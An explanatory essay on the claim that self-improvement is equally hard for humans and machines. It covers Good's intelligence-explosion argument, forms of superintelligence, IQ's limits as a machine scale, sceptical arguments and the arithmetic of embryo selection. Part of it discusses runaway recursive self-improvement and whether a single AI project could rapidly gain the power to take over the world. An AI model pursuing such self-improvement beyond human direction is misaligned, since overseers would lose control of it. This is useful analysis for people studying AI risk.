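# Copying, speed and the claim that humans and machines find self-improvement equally hard

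## What it means for a mind to improve itself

A mind, or a group of minds of one kind, improves itself when it raises its own later ability, either directly, as a person does by studying, or by making better successors. The idea matters most in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where many writers expect that machines able to do AI research will speed up the arrival of still better machines. Others doubt this, partly because humans have been intelligent for a very long time without finding a way to make themselves much cleverer, and a machine of human ability might get just as stuck. The parity claim is that improving a machine mind is about as hard, and so about as slow, as improving a human one. In its hopeful form, if biologists can improve people as fast as engineers improve software, enhanced humans could keep pace with machines.

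Both forms depend on what one means by "improving" and by "hard", and writers on the subject use both words loosely.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic case for runaway self-improvement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at the wartime codebreaking centre Bletchley Park. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, started from a definition: an ultraintelligent machine far outdoes every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The rest takes only a few lines, which organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reprints:

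1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person can.
3. It could therefore design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again.
4. As this repeats, machine ability leaves human ability far behind. Good called the process an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

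Step 3 is the least rigorous, because a machine that beats every human designer might still fail to beat its own design, just as the best watchmaker in the world does not necessarily make a better watch each year. The argument also doesn't establish how fast improvement would happen. An intelligence explosion, as defined here, is a run of self-improvement in which each gain makes the next come sooner, but Good's steps would be just as valid if each round took a century. Good wrongly predicted that the first such machine would "more probable than not" be built within the twentieth century. Good's guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better.

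In Good's version no machine has to alter itself, since it only has to build a successor. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to revive the argument, puts self-alteration at the centre. In a short piece for Edge, Bostrom describes a "seed AI", a machine that is advanced enough and easy enough to modify that it can make a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Bostrom starts from a machine of roughly human level, where Good starts far above it. That makes the argument more relevant to the parity claim and also more exposed to it, because "easy to modify" is exactly what a believer in parity would deny. (The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt Good's sketch with explicit premises.)

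### Better minds, more minds, faster minds

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), offers a comparison with a baker, who can improve by baking better cakes, baking more of them, or baking each one faster. The comparison fits the book's three forms of superintelligence fairly well.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they take. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now. People can improve it by adding members or by organising the existing ones better. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it.

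The three are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Groups do well on tasks that split into parts, but their members have to spend time communicating. They can also be slow when they act as a group. A shop can stop someone from stealing chewing gum as quickly as one employee can move, but any cleverness the company as a whole contributes went into its procedures months before.

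Fast parts do not guarantee fast thought. Good thought computers had a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he still expected that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once.

Bostrom adds that each form could eventually lead to the others. A large or fast group of researchers might work out how to build better minds, and a better mind might work out how to build faster computers. So the forms differ in what they can do immediately (their "direct reach") but may be equal in what they can eventually do (their "indirect reach"). For the parity claim, what matters most is how long it takes to get from one form to another. A university achieves more than any of its members could, but founding another university doesn't make anyone's brain quicker or deeper. If machines gain mainly in number or speed, their improvement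 is not directly comparable to human enhancement, which aims at better individual minds.

### Six meanings of "difficult"

"Equally hard" can mean at least six things.

- Insight: how much someone has to understand before a change does any good. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, so the answer is sometimes "very little".
- Size of the gain: how much ability one successful change adds.
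- Cost: the money, labour, materials and energy for each attempt and, where the subject is a person, the risk to that person.
- Cycle time: the time from trying a change to a mind to knowing whether it worked.
- Ceiling: the level beyond which a method gives nothing more.
- Compounding: whether one gain makes the next one easier or quicker to get.

Parity between humans and machines can hold in one respect and fail in another. Brain scientists and AI researchers might be equally ignorant of what makes a mind clever, which would give them parity in insight. They would still differ in cycle time if one group could run a hundred blind trials while the other waited for the result of one. A method with a short cycle may also hit a low ceiling after a few rounds and end up behind a slower method that keeps producing gains.

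The same measures of cost, cycle time, insight and ceiling can count against fast machine progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, lists frictions that would remain even if AI did all AI research. Training runs, experiments and new hardware would still take time, energy and money. New ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Systems that improve by repeating one procedure often level off, and the report cites as an example AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Someone could accept all of these points and still think that humans face worse frictions.

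Compounding is the measure on which an explosion depends, and some simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that each gain doubles a system's ability, that the first doubling takes one year, and that every later one takes *r* times as long as the one before it. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹ years.

If *r* is 1, ability doubles every year and ten doublings take ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is 1.5, because each step is harder than the last and the extra ability does not make up for it, ten doublings take about 113 years. If *r* is 0.5, ten doublings take just under two years, and in theory so would any larger number. Mathematicians call this last pattern hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing physical grows to infinity, and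 Genewein and colleagues note that frictions normally bend such a curve into an S shape long before that date, though nobody knows where the bend would come for AI.

Good is in effect claiming that *r* stays below 1 for long enough to matter, but the four steps of his argument give no reason to expect a value of 0.5 rather than 1.5. Someone who thinks humans and machines find self-improvement equally hard could accept that machines will improve machines and dispute only the value of *r*.

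### Why IQ is a poor scale for machines

The phrase "doubles a system's ability" in the arithmetic above assumes that ability can be measured in units. The usual scale for people, IQ (intelligence quotient), has no such units because an IQ score is a rank. Testers compare each person's raw score with those of people of the same age, then fit the ranks to a bell curve centered at 100. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* shows the procedure on a simulated population of 24 million. The researchers divided the population into groups of about 11,000 people with the same birthday, ranked each group on a 31-item test, and converted the ranks into IQ scores.

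The spread of IQ scores is set by convention. Statisticians measure spread in standard deviations, and on a bell curve about 68 percent of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The Wechsler tests set the standard deviation at 15 points, so about 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115 and roughly 2 percent score above 130. The review *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* gives 16 points for the Stanford–Binet and Culture Fair tests. On the Wechsler scale, IQ = 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is how many standard deviations above or below average a person's rank puts them. Someone who outscores 84 percent of their age group has a *z* of 1 and an IQ of 115.

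IQ scores rank people but do not measure quantities of ability, so the step from 100 to 115 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 115 to 130. In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) criticise a common way of diagnosing learning disabilities, partly because it requires test scores to have properties they lack. IQ also cannot register an improvement in everyone at once. Raw scores in many countries rose through the twentieth century by the equivalent of about three points a decade, but the average went back to 100 each time testers drew up new norms. By the formula, an IQ of 200 belongs to about one person in 76 billion, several times the number of people alive, so "a machine with an IQ of 200" has no clear meaning and "an IQ of 2,000" is meaningless.

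A further problem with machines is that the test may not measure the same thing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare using such a test on a machine to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may show a number but the robot has no pulse. They require "measurement invariance", which means that two test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Testers have to check this before they use a test on a new group, and Sühr and colleagues argue that a language model's score means little until someone has done so.

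Practice also makes the comparison unreliable. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that language models have access to more old tests and practice material than a person could memorise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that if training data overlaps with the test, models that train on more data may score higher without being more intelligent. A machine's IQ could therefore rise only because it trained on more data.

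Perhaps the most serious problem with using a single score to measure a mind is that its abilities may be uneven. A single score works well enough for people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes AI ability as "jagged". An average would hide differences like those seen in 2025, when the best models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while models often did badly at counting the objects in a picture.

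IQ is still usable for human enhancement, where the question is how far one person moves relative to others. For machines, it makes more sense to ask what work they can do and how much human work that would replace. Genewein and colleagues count a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. This standard is much clearer than an IQ, but it combines quality, number and speed in a single test.

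### Training and running a model

Most of today's leading AI models are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and the model consists of the weights and the program that runs them. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a person setting them by hand. The network makes a guess about an example, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model typically guesses the next token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word.

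The first and largest stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

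Running the finished model is separate from training it and takes far less computation. An operator loads the weights onto chips, and each running copy is called an instance. The instance reads a request as tokens and writes its answer one token at a time, normally without changing its weights. The weights are a file, so an operator can copy them and run many instances at once. Developers also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more tokens but improves results on hard problems.

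A person or a machine could make a better model by training a new one from scratch, by training the existing weights further, or by leaving the weights alone and giving the instance better tools or more tokens to think with. The *International AI Safety Report* states that gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a better system does not always require a new round of pre-training.

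A made-up case shows how this differs from the human timetable. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a clinic alters an embryo in a way that should raise intelligence, and a laboratory starts training a model by a new recipe. The child is born that autumn. A school-age IQ test in the mid-2030s gives the first indication of whether the change worked, so one cycle takes most of a decade. The child will take longer to become a parent. *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* uses typical parental ages of 24 for mothers and 28 for fathers, give or take six or seven years, to date a family's bones. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites a long-term interval between generations of 26 to 30 years. On these figures, the next human generation would begin in about 2055.

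If the laboratory takes a whole year to train and test a model, which is a generous allowance if pre-training takes weeks or months, it will have its answer by January 2028 and can start on a successor the same day. By 2055 it will have gone through 28 model generations to the clinic's one. This comparison covers only cycle time. Twenty-eight small gains could add up to less than one large one, and if each model costs more than the last, the laboratory might run out of money well before 2055.

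## The argument that humans and machines face the same difficulty

Most people who believe that humans and machines find self-improvement equally hard start from the view that minds are hard to improve because nobody understands them well enough. They think a clever machine would understand itself no better than clever people understand themselves. A laboratory that produces 28 generations of models in the time a clinic takes to produce one generation would then gain nothing from its speed if nobody there knew how to make the next model better.

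Some of the numbered premises below are tagged "insight" or "rate". "Insight" has the meaning given earlier, and "rate" covers both cycle time and compounding. An argument based only on insight needs a further step to support any conclusion about rate, and several of these arguments omit it.

### The track record of clever people

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued from the record of clever people in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a *New Yorker* essay of March 2021. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang finds an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely one examines the assumptions behind it. Chiang's example is IQ. Some people have an IQ of 160, but none of them has raised anybody from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than improving a genius. As premises:

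1. If high intelligence brought the power to raise intelligence, the cleverest people would have raised the intelligence of people at the low end. (Insight)
2. They have not.
3. A clever machine would be in the same position as clever people. (Insight)
4. So there is no reason to expect a clever machine to make itself cleverer and cleverer. (Rate)

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument on Econlib in 2013. He observed that adults with high IQs do not get smarter as they age, and that even those who spend their careers studying intelligence do not seem to get smarter.

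The claim that nobody has raised a person's intelligence holds up fairly well for adults but less well for children. Babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, usually develop severe intellectual disability without treatment, but a special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage. One of Caplan's readers also mentioned parents who protect their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency. Chiang could fairly answer that these measures prevent a loss and add nothing to a healthy brain. Still, doctors could prevent the damage once they knew which substance caused it, without a theory of how brains think or an IQ of 160.

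A bigger weakness is the assumption that intelligence should be enough without tools. Surgical skill helps with heart transplants, but the best surgeon in 1500 could not have done one without modern tools. The same reader, who signed as Carl, noted that people had no technology for rewriting their own genes to become cleverer, while programmers could already rewrite software to improve it.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives this objection a more careful form. Chalmers calls a method of making intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent systems, and then reasons as follows:

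1. If people build AI of human level, they will do it by an extendible method, or by one that soon leads to an extendible method. (Insight)
2. People will be able to extend that method soon afterwards. (Rate)
3. Extending it will produce AI above the human level.

The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, because the other two more or less follow from the definition. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not lead to cleverer babies. Simulating a brain has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation of an average brain is still an average brain. Training looks more promising, because engineers who have trained a machine to human level can look for a better learning algorithm or train for longer.

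If Chalmers is right, the people with IQs of 160 failed partly because they had no such method to work on. The machine also doesn't have to do anything clever at the first step, since the engineers who got it to human level can continue their work. But the word "easily" in the definition assumes a lot, because a method could improve steadily for years and then stall at about human level. Chalmers accepts that this is possible but thinks the limit is unlikely to be just there. Chess programs, at least, passed human level without stalling. Another of Caplan's readers pointed out in 2013 that fairly cheap software already had a rating above 3,000, against about 2,800 for the greatest human players.

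François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued that if brainpower were what mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would be solving the great outstanding problems and gaining exceptional control over their surroundings, but that they are not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the intelligence-explosion idea, responded for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued mainly that human brains are too alike for their differences to show much about what is possible.

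Part of the reason is genetic. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten parts to work together, and half the population had the genes for each part. Only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power 10) would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complicated mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, so Einstein must have had much the same machinery as everyone else. No genius has ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal, or one that ran 10,000 times faster.

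Yudkowsky's example of a system outside the human range is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was far better than any human player, whereas no person working alone could reinvent centuries of Go strategy. This is good evidence that the best human performance is not a general limit. It is much weaker evidence about self-improvement, because every game of Go has a clear winner, people designed the program, and learning Go did not make it better at designing programs.

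### Whether an AI could understand its own workings

Chalmers takes it for granted that engineers can easily change an AI. Software does seem easier to change than a brain, but a sceptic can explain this in a way that gives an advanced AI no advantage:

1. People find programs easier to change than brains.
2. The reason is not physical, because moving matter about on a disk is not obviously easier than moving it about in a brain. Programmers have an advantage because they have languages that translate between the machine's operations and human thought. (Insight)
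3. People could invent those languages only because the programs were so much simpler than the people writing them. (Insight)
4. An advanced AI will not be simpler than itself. (Insight)
5. So it will find itself about as hard to improve as people find their own brains. (Insight and rate)

Neural networks make this argument stronger than it would be for ordinary software. An engineer can know exactly how a model learned and still be unable to tell, from reading its weights, which ones to change to give it a particular skill. Similarly, a psychologist may know a lot about schooling and heredity but not how to rewire an adult's brain. A model that examined its own weights would start with the same problem.

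However, nobody has to read the weights to get a better model. The training procedure is much simpler than the model it produces, and people wrote it with a known objective. An engineer, or an AI doing an engineer's job, can change the size of the network or how strongly each error shifts the weights, train again, and compare the results on problems the model has not seen. Copying helps because many slightly different versions can run side by side. Similar experiments are possible with people, through a new way of teaching or a change to an embryo's genes, but the results take years. Machines would lose this advantage only if training a model took about twenty years. So even if all the premises about insight are true, the conclusion about rate does not follow.

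On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, one reader suggested that an experimenter could improve a brain-like pattern running on a computer without a general theory of intelligence, by adding some neurons and seeing whether it ran mazes better. Another commenter suggested that a person's parents could hand over their "fabrication procedure" just as an AI's makers could. A reader replied that even complete knowledge of both parents' DNA would not explain how to make their child, whereas an AI would arrive in a culture that already knew in detail how to produce it.

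A third reader raised a better objection, that a mind may be unable to judge one cleverer than itself. An AI might not be able to tell whether a modified version of itself was "more intelligent and sane" or "more intelligent and insane". This isn't much of an obstacle for work with checkable answers, since a weak chess player can discover that an opponent is stronger by losing. It is a much more serious problem for judgement or goals, for which there may be no such test.

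Fast feedback also has limits. A model might be even harder to understand than a brain, in which case its makers could see that a change helped without learning anything they can use next time. And some skills can only be tested in the real world. If a simulated factory is a poor guide to a real one, a machine learning to run factories has to wait as long as a human manager would for results from a real factory.

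### Being good at a task and being good at improving

AlphaGo Zero's failure to get any better at designing programs is an example of what Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, calls the "meta-intelligence" argument. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, considers it one of the strongest arguments against a runaway:

1. The ability to do a task is different from the ability to improve how well one does it. (Insight)
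2. A mind can have a great deal of the first and very little of the second. (Insight)
3. So a machine that matches people at ordinary tasks may still be unable to improve itself quickly. (Insight and rate)

Walsh supports the second premise with examples from machines and humans. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had made computers much better at recognising speech and objects, but those successes had done nothing to improve deep learning itself. People had made every improvement to the algorithms, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general. Raw IQ scores have risen slowly over the past century, and Walsh thinks that raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful now as it was a hundred years ago.

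The distinction is sound, and it is decisive for most tasks. A perfect speech recogniser will never write a better learning algorithm. But in AI research the two abilities are nearly the same. A machine that is good at designing learning systems is good at improving machines like itself, whatever its other abilities. Good's argument started from the same point, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.

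Chalmers saw the difficulty and offered a version of the argument that leaves out intelligence altogether. It needs some ability, called *G*, such that a system with more *G* can build systems with proportionately more *G* again. Programming might be one. It also needs a second ability, *H*, that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and *H* has to rise when *G* rises far enough. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, *G* grows with each generation and pulls *H* up with it. Whether any real ability behaves like *G* is a question for experiment. (The philosopher David Thorstad, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, objects that Chalmers conflates the ability to design with intelligence.)

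Walsh's evidence about machines is out of date, and so is Hanson's similar claim in *Foom Update* (Overcoming Bias, May 2022) that the impressive new systems had done basically no self-improvement. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and doing a growing share of the research. Their skill at tasks has therefore contributed to better AI, although people still direct much of the work and the systems are not yet improving themselves alone.

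The part of Walsh's case that survives concerns rate. Learning algorithms often reach a level on some task beyond which no amount of adjustment helps, and an AI researcher made of software could run into the same wall. Walsh never claimed that machines would stay below people. In 2016 he expected them to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, with people doing much of the programming, and he doubted only that their ability would then grow exponentially. (He also argued that more speed would not be enough, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess.)

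### Why people and institutions have not run away

The essay *AI self-improvement is possible* attributes to Hanson an argument that is about rate nearly all the way through. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People and institutions have long been able to apply their intelligence to becoming more intelligent.
2. None of them has become vastly more intelligent by doing so.
3. So applying intelligence to intelligence must have diminishing returns. (Rate)
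4. Machines will face the same diminishing returns and level off at a similar height. (Rate)

Hanson and Hanania's podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023) gives firms as one example. A large firm is already a kind of superintelligence, because it can do things that no individual can, but firms improve only slowly.

Diminishing returns can stop runaway self-improvement. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even an endless series of such gains compounds to only about 21 percent. The argument has to show that returns do fall like this, and that they fall in machines for the same reasons as in humans.

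One problem is that humanity as a whole has not levelled off. Chiang himself thinks that this kind of self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole" and not in individuals, as de Vries quotes him in *Until Its Time Comes*. Each generation inherits writing, mathematics and better tools, and uses them to make more. Chollet holds a similar view and adds that the progress is only linear. He says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before.

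Yudkowsky partly agrees about recent science and blames bureaucracy, but he points out that world output has grown exponentially. In 2014, Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at fifteen years. A constant doubling time corresponds to *r* = 1 in the previous section's arithmetic, which is neither an explosion nor a plateau. Output is not the same as intelligence, and it can grow while discoveries get harder to make. Even so, the example Chiang and Chollet prefer fits badly with the claim that self-improvers stall.

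The comparison with firms has another weakness, because firms may be slow for reasons peculiar to people. Workers exchange ideas by talking and typing, and every newborn has to learn everything from the beginning. Yudkowsky's example is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters. A thousand people coordinating by conversation are evidently much less than a thousand times as good as one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* adds that large organisations are only somewhat superintelligent, so they may be a poor guide to anything much cleverer. But a large group of machines would also have to divide up and check its work, and could lose efficiency in doing so.

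Evolution gives some evidence about returns near the human level, but people interpret it in opposite ways. *AI self-improvement is possible* notes that early apes differed far more from the first mammals, genetically and physically, than humans differ from early apes, yet the step from apes to humans brought the larger gain in intelligence. This suggests that returns were not diminishing. Hanson counts the same small difference in his favour. His reasons, in a list reprinted by Luke Muehlhauser, include that human and primate brains differ only modestly and that humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture. If that is right, the large gain came more from the ability to learn from one another than from better brains.

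The same essay suggests that human children already improve themselves, and that this is why childhood lasts so long. One reader's more mundane explanation is that a baby born with a much bigger brain would probably kill its mother, so a lot of growth has to wait until after birth. The long childhood is therefore weak evidence either way.

Hanson's fullest statement of his doubts is a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, and its target is narrower than the parity claim. He expects machines to become better than people at nearly all mental work eventually, and he accepts that they may greatly speed up economic growth. He does not believe that one project, with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from being weaker than one person to being able to take over the world. His reasons are:

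1. Intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, and each task uses many separate parts, or "modules". (Insight)
2. So there is no single place where someone could improve it. (Insight)
3. A project that wanted to out-innovate the world would need better versions of thousands of modules, while everybody else was also improving theirs. (Rate)

Hanson compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In Overcoming Bias' *Is The City-ularity Near?* he also argues that land in New York is valuable mainly because of how the city is organised, with so many people near others they want to deal with. Such value is hard to produce by changing one thing.

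Language models don't fit the picture of separate modules very well, since one training procedure produces a system that can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Hanson remarked in 2022 on how wide a range of tasks the new systems could handle with fairly simple designs. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) he put more weight on how many unusual things a runaway would require at once. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method allowed, the new method would have to work across very many tasks, and the gains would have to continue over many orders of magnitude. He may well be right that this is unlikely for a single project. But if all the leading projects improved quickly together, people could fall behind all of them even if none pulled far ahead of the others.

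### Enhanced humans who keep pace

The sceptical versions bring machines down to human speed. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, tries to bring humans up to machine speed. Pearce, a philosopher, imagines "biohackers" who rewrite their own genes with the help of AI:

1. People will learn to edit the genes of living adults in ways that greatly raise intelligence. (Insight)
2. Cleverer people will build better AI tools, and better tools will help them find the next edit. (Rate)
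3. So people will drive the intelligence explosion and will not merely watch it. (Rate)

Biology may well have room for large gains. In the replies to Caplan on Econlib, Carl argued that nobody carries all the genetic variants that raise intelligence, and that a person who did would be well beyond the smartest people known. His argument concerns how large the gains could be, but Pearce's conclusion also requires them to be fast.

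Pearce concedes that changes to embryos that pass from parents to children would take a long time to add up, which he estimates at hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. He therefore turns to adults, who could alter themselves repeatedly without waiting for children to grow up. But he also says that proper trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most such trials, though he expects biohackers to make the changes anyway.

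Skipping trials reduces paperwork but does not produce results any sooner. In Pearce's own example, researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, and the mice learned better but also seemed to feel more pain. A person who copied the experiment might add a second change to dull the pain, but that change could have its own side effects, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Because nearly everyone's genes are different, a change that helped one biohacker might harm another. Someone who feels cleverer after making five changes does not know which of them worked, or what any of them will do in ten years.

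Pearce proposes to avoid the delay by testing the changes in a computer simulation first, adjusting and re-running it until it gives a good result. This would greatly shorten each cycle if the simulation could predict how a new gene alters an adult mind. But that would require a detailed working model of a human brain, and anyone who had one would have much of what they needed to build a digital mind that could be improved without altering a living person. Pearce's loop has a similar weakness, because the better tools in it would also be available to people who build AI. Pearce himself notes that software is "copyable without limit" and that programmers can edit and test it quickly and cheaply.

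Chalmers expects brain enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a brain that keeps its biological core also keeps limits on its speed and probably on its design. Pearce might not object strongly, since his future humans also run AI on chips in their brains. Chalmers counts a mind with computer parts of that kind as artificial. If people kept up by moving more and more of their thinking onto chips, Pearce could call the result a human success even though Chalmers could call it AI.

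## How much embryo selection can raise intelligence

Parents can already buy one kind of genetic enhancement, though it is much more modest than the gene rewriting that Pearce hopes for. In embryo selection, a couple going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) uses genetic scores to choose which embryo to implant. The procedure doesn't alter the embryo's DNA, so the child is one the couple might have had anyway.

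A laboratory can rank embryos without anyone knowing what any of the genetic variants do in the brain, so that ignorance doesn't prevent people from using selection. The more serious limit is the size of the gain, which we can estimate with fairly simple arithmetic.

### One round, from egg collection to birth

A round starts with weeks of hormone treatment so that several of the woman's eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs in a minor operation, and a laboratory fertilises them. According to *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019), one round typically yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five.

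After a few days, an embryologist takes a biopsy from each embryo. The sample is often only five to ten cells from the part that will become the placenta, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025). These cells contain very little DNA, so the laboratory makes millions of copies of it before a machine reads the sequence. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes these steps at Herasight, a company with a laboratory in North Carolina, which also takes blood or saliva from the parents.

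A computer then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, a number that predicts a trait by adding up the effects of thousands of genetic variants, almost all of them small. The effects come from earlier studies of hundreds of thousands of adults. If people with one version of a variant do slightly better on intelligence tests than people with another, that version raises the score slightly.

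The couple receives the scores and chooses an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the uterus. If the pregnancy succeeds, the child is born about nine months later, but the parents will wait years to learn how intelligent the child is.

### The expected gain

A couple that chose blindly would on average get an average embryo. The gain from selection is therefore the difference between the embryo with the highest score and the average of all the couple's embryos. In IQ points, its expected size is

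gain = 15 × *r* × 0.707 × E(*n*).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which turns the result into points.

The *r* measures within-family prediction, or how well the score predicts differences in ability between siblings. It is unrelated to the *r* in the earlier arithmetic about doublings. If one sibling's score is one population standard deviation higher than the other's, the first sibling's ability will be *r* standard deviations higher on average. A score with no predictive value has an *r* of 0. The best published estimate for a score now on sale is 0.448.

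The factor of 0.707 accounts for siblings' polygenic scores varying less than those of the whole population. About half the population's variance in these scores comes from differences between couples' averages, which a couple can't select on when choosing among their own embryos. The other half comes from chance in which of each parent's variants an embryo inherits. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the standard deviation of siblings' scores is √0.5, or about 0.707, times that of the population.

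E(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average. For example, the tallest of ten random people will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations taller than average. For ten embryos, the formula gives 15 × 0.448 × 0.707 × 1.539, or about 7.3 points.

| Embryos | E(*n*) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 2.7 |
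| 5 | 1.163 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 11.9 |

Adding more embryos brings diminishing returns. Selecting the best of ten embryos gains 7.3 points, and selecting the best of a hundred adds fewer than five more, so a much larger gain would need either a better score or several rounds of selection. The gain is proportional to *r*, but a score explains *r*² of the variation in ability, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much of that variation.

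A gain of 7.3 points would be hard to notice in one child, but it would considerably increase the number of exceptional people in a large group. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If a whole population moved up by 7.3 points and its spread stayed the same, about one in 170 would, more than four times as many. Always choosing the top scorer would narrow the spread a little, to about 14.5 points, so there would be about three and a half times as many. These extra people would still be within the range that humans already reach.

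Parents will also often choose the wrong embryo. If a couple has two embryos and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a typical figure, then with an *r* of 0.448 the embryo with the higher score would become the child with the higher IQ about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

### Why most couples would gain less

Ten viable embryos is optimistic. With the median of five, the expected gain is 5.5 points, assuming the top-scoring embryo becomes a baby. But many transfers fail. If each has an even chance of success and the couple transfers embryos in order of score until one succeeds, they will have their first choice about half the time, their second about a quarter of the time, and occasionally their last. Averaged over the couples who have a baby, the expected gain falls to about 3.1 points.

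The expected gain also depends on ancestry, because most of the genetic data comes from people of European descent. Many variants in a score don't affect intelligence themselves but tend to be inherited with variants that do, and these pairings differ between populations. When Herasight's researchers tested their score on American children, it kept 89 percent of its effect among Hispanic children, 66 percent among African Americans and 59 percent among East Asian Americans, although the last group had only 136 children. If prediction among siblings weakens by the same proportion, an African American couple with ten embryos could expect a gain of about 4.8 points instead of 7.3.

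Parents also care about traits other than IQ. In an interview in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most of them do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. One of Herasight's clients told NPR that he mainly wanted to lower his child's risk of Alzheimer's disease, though he and his wife also hoped for the smartest children possible. A couple who gave equal weight to IQ and an unrelated health score would lose about 30 percent of the IQ gain, reducing it from 5.5 points to 3.9.

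### Where the figure of 0.448 comes from

The estimate of *r* comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), by researchers at Herasight. They built their score largely from UK Biobank, a British health study with genetic data and test results for several hundred thousand volunteers. They left out pairs of siblings and later tested the score on them.

Siblings provide the best test of a genetic score, because a score can predict differences between strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing an embryo. Suppose some variants are more common in well-off families, whose children also go to better schools. The score will then treat the effect of the schools as an effect of those variants. Siblings mostly share a home and a social class, and they inherit their parents' variants at random. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to be more intelligent,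 the genes are probably the reason.

In 4,642 pairs of UK Biobank siblings, the researchers compared the score with results on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The score's effect was 0.406 when they ignored family ties and about 88 percent as large, 0.355, between siblings.

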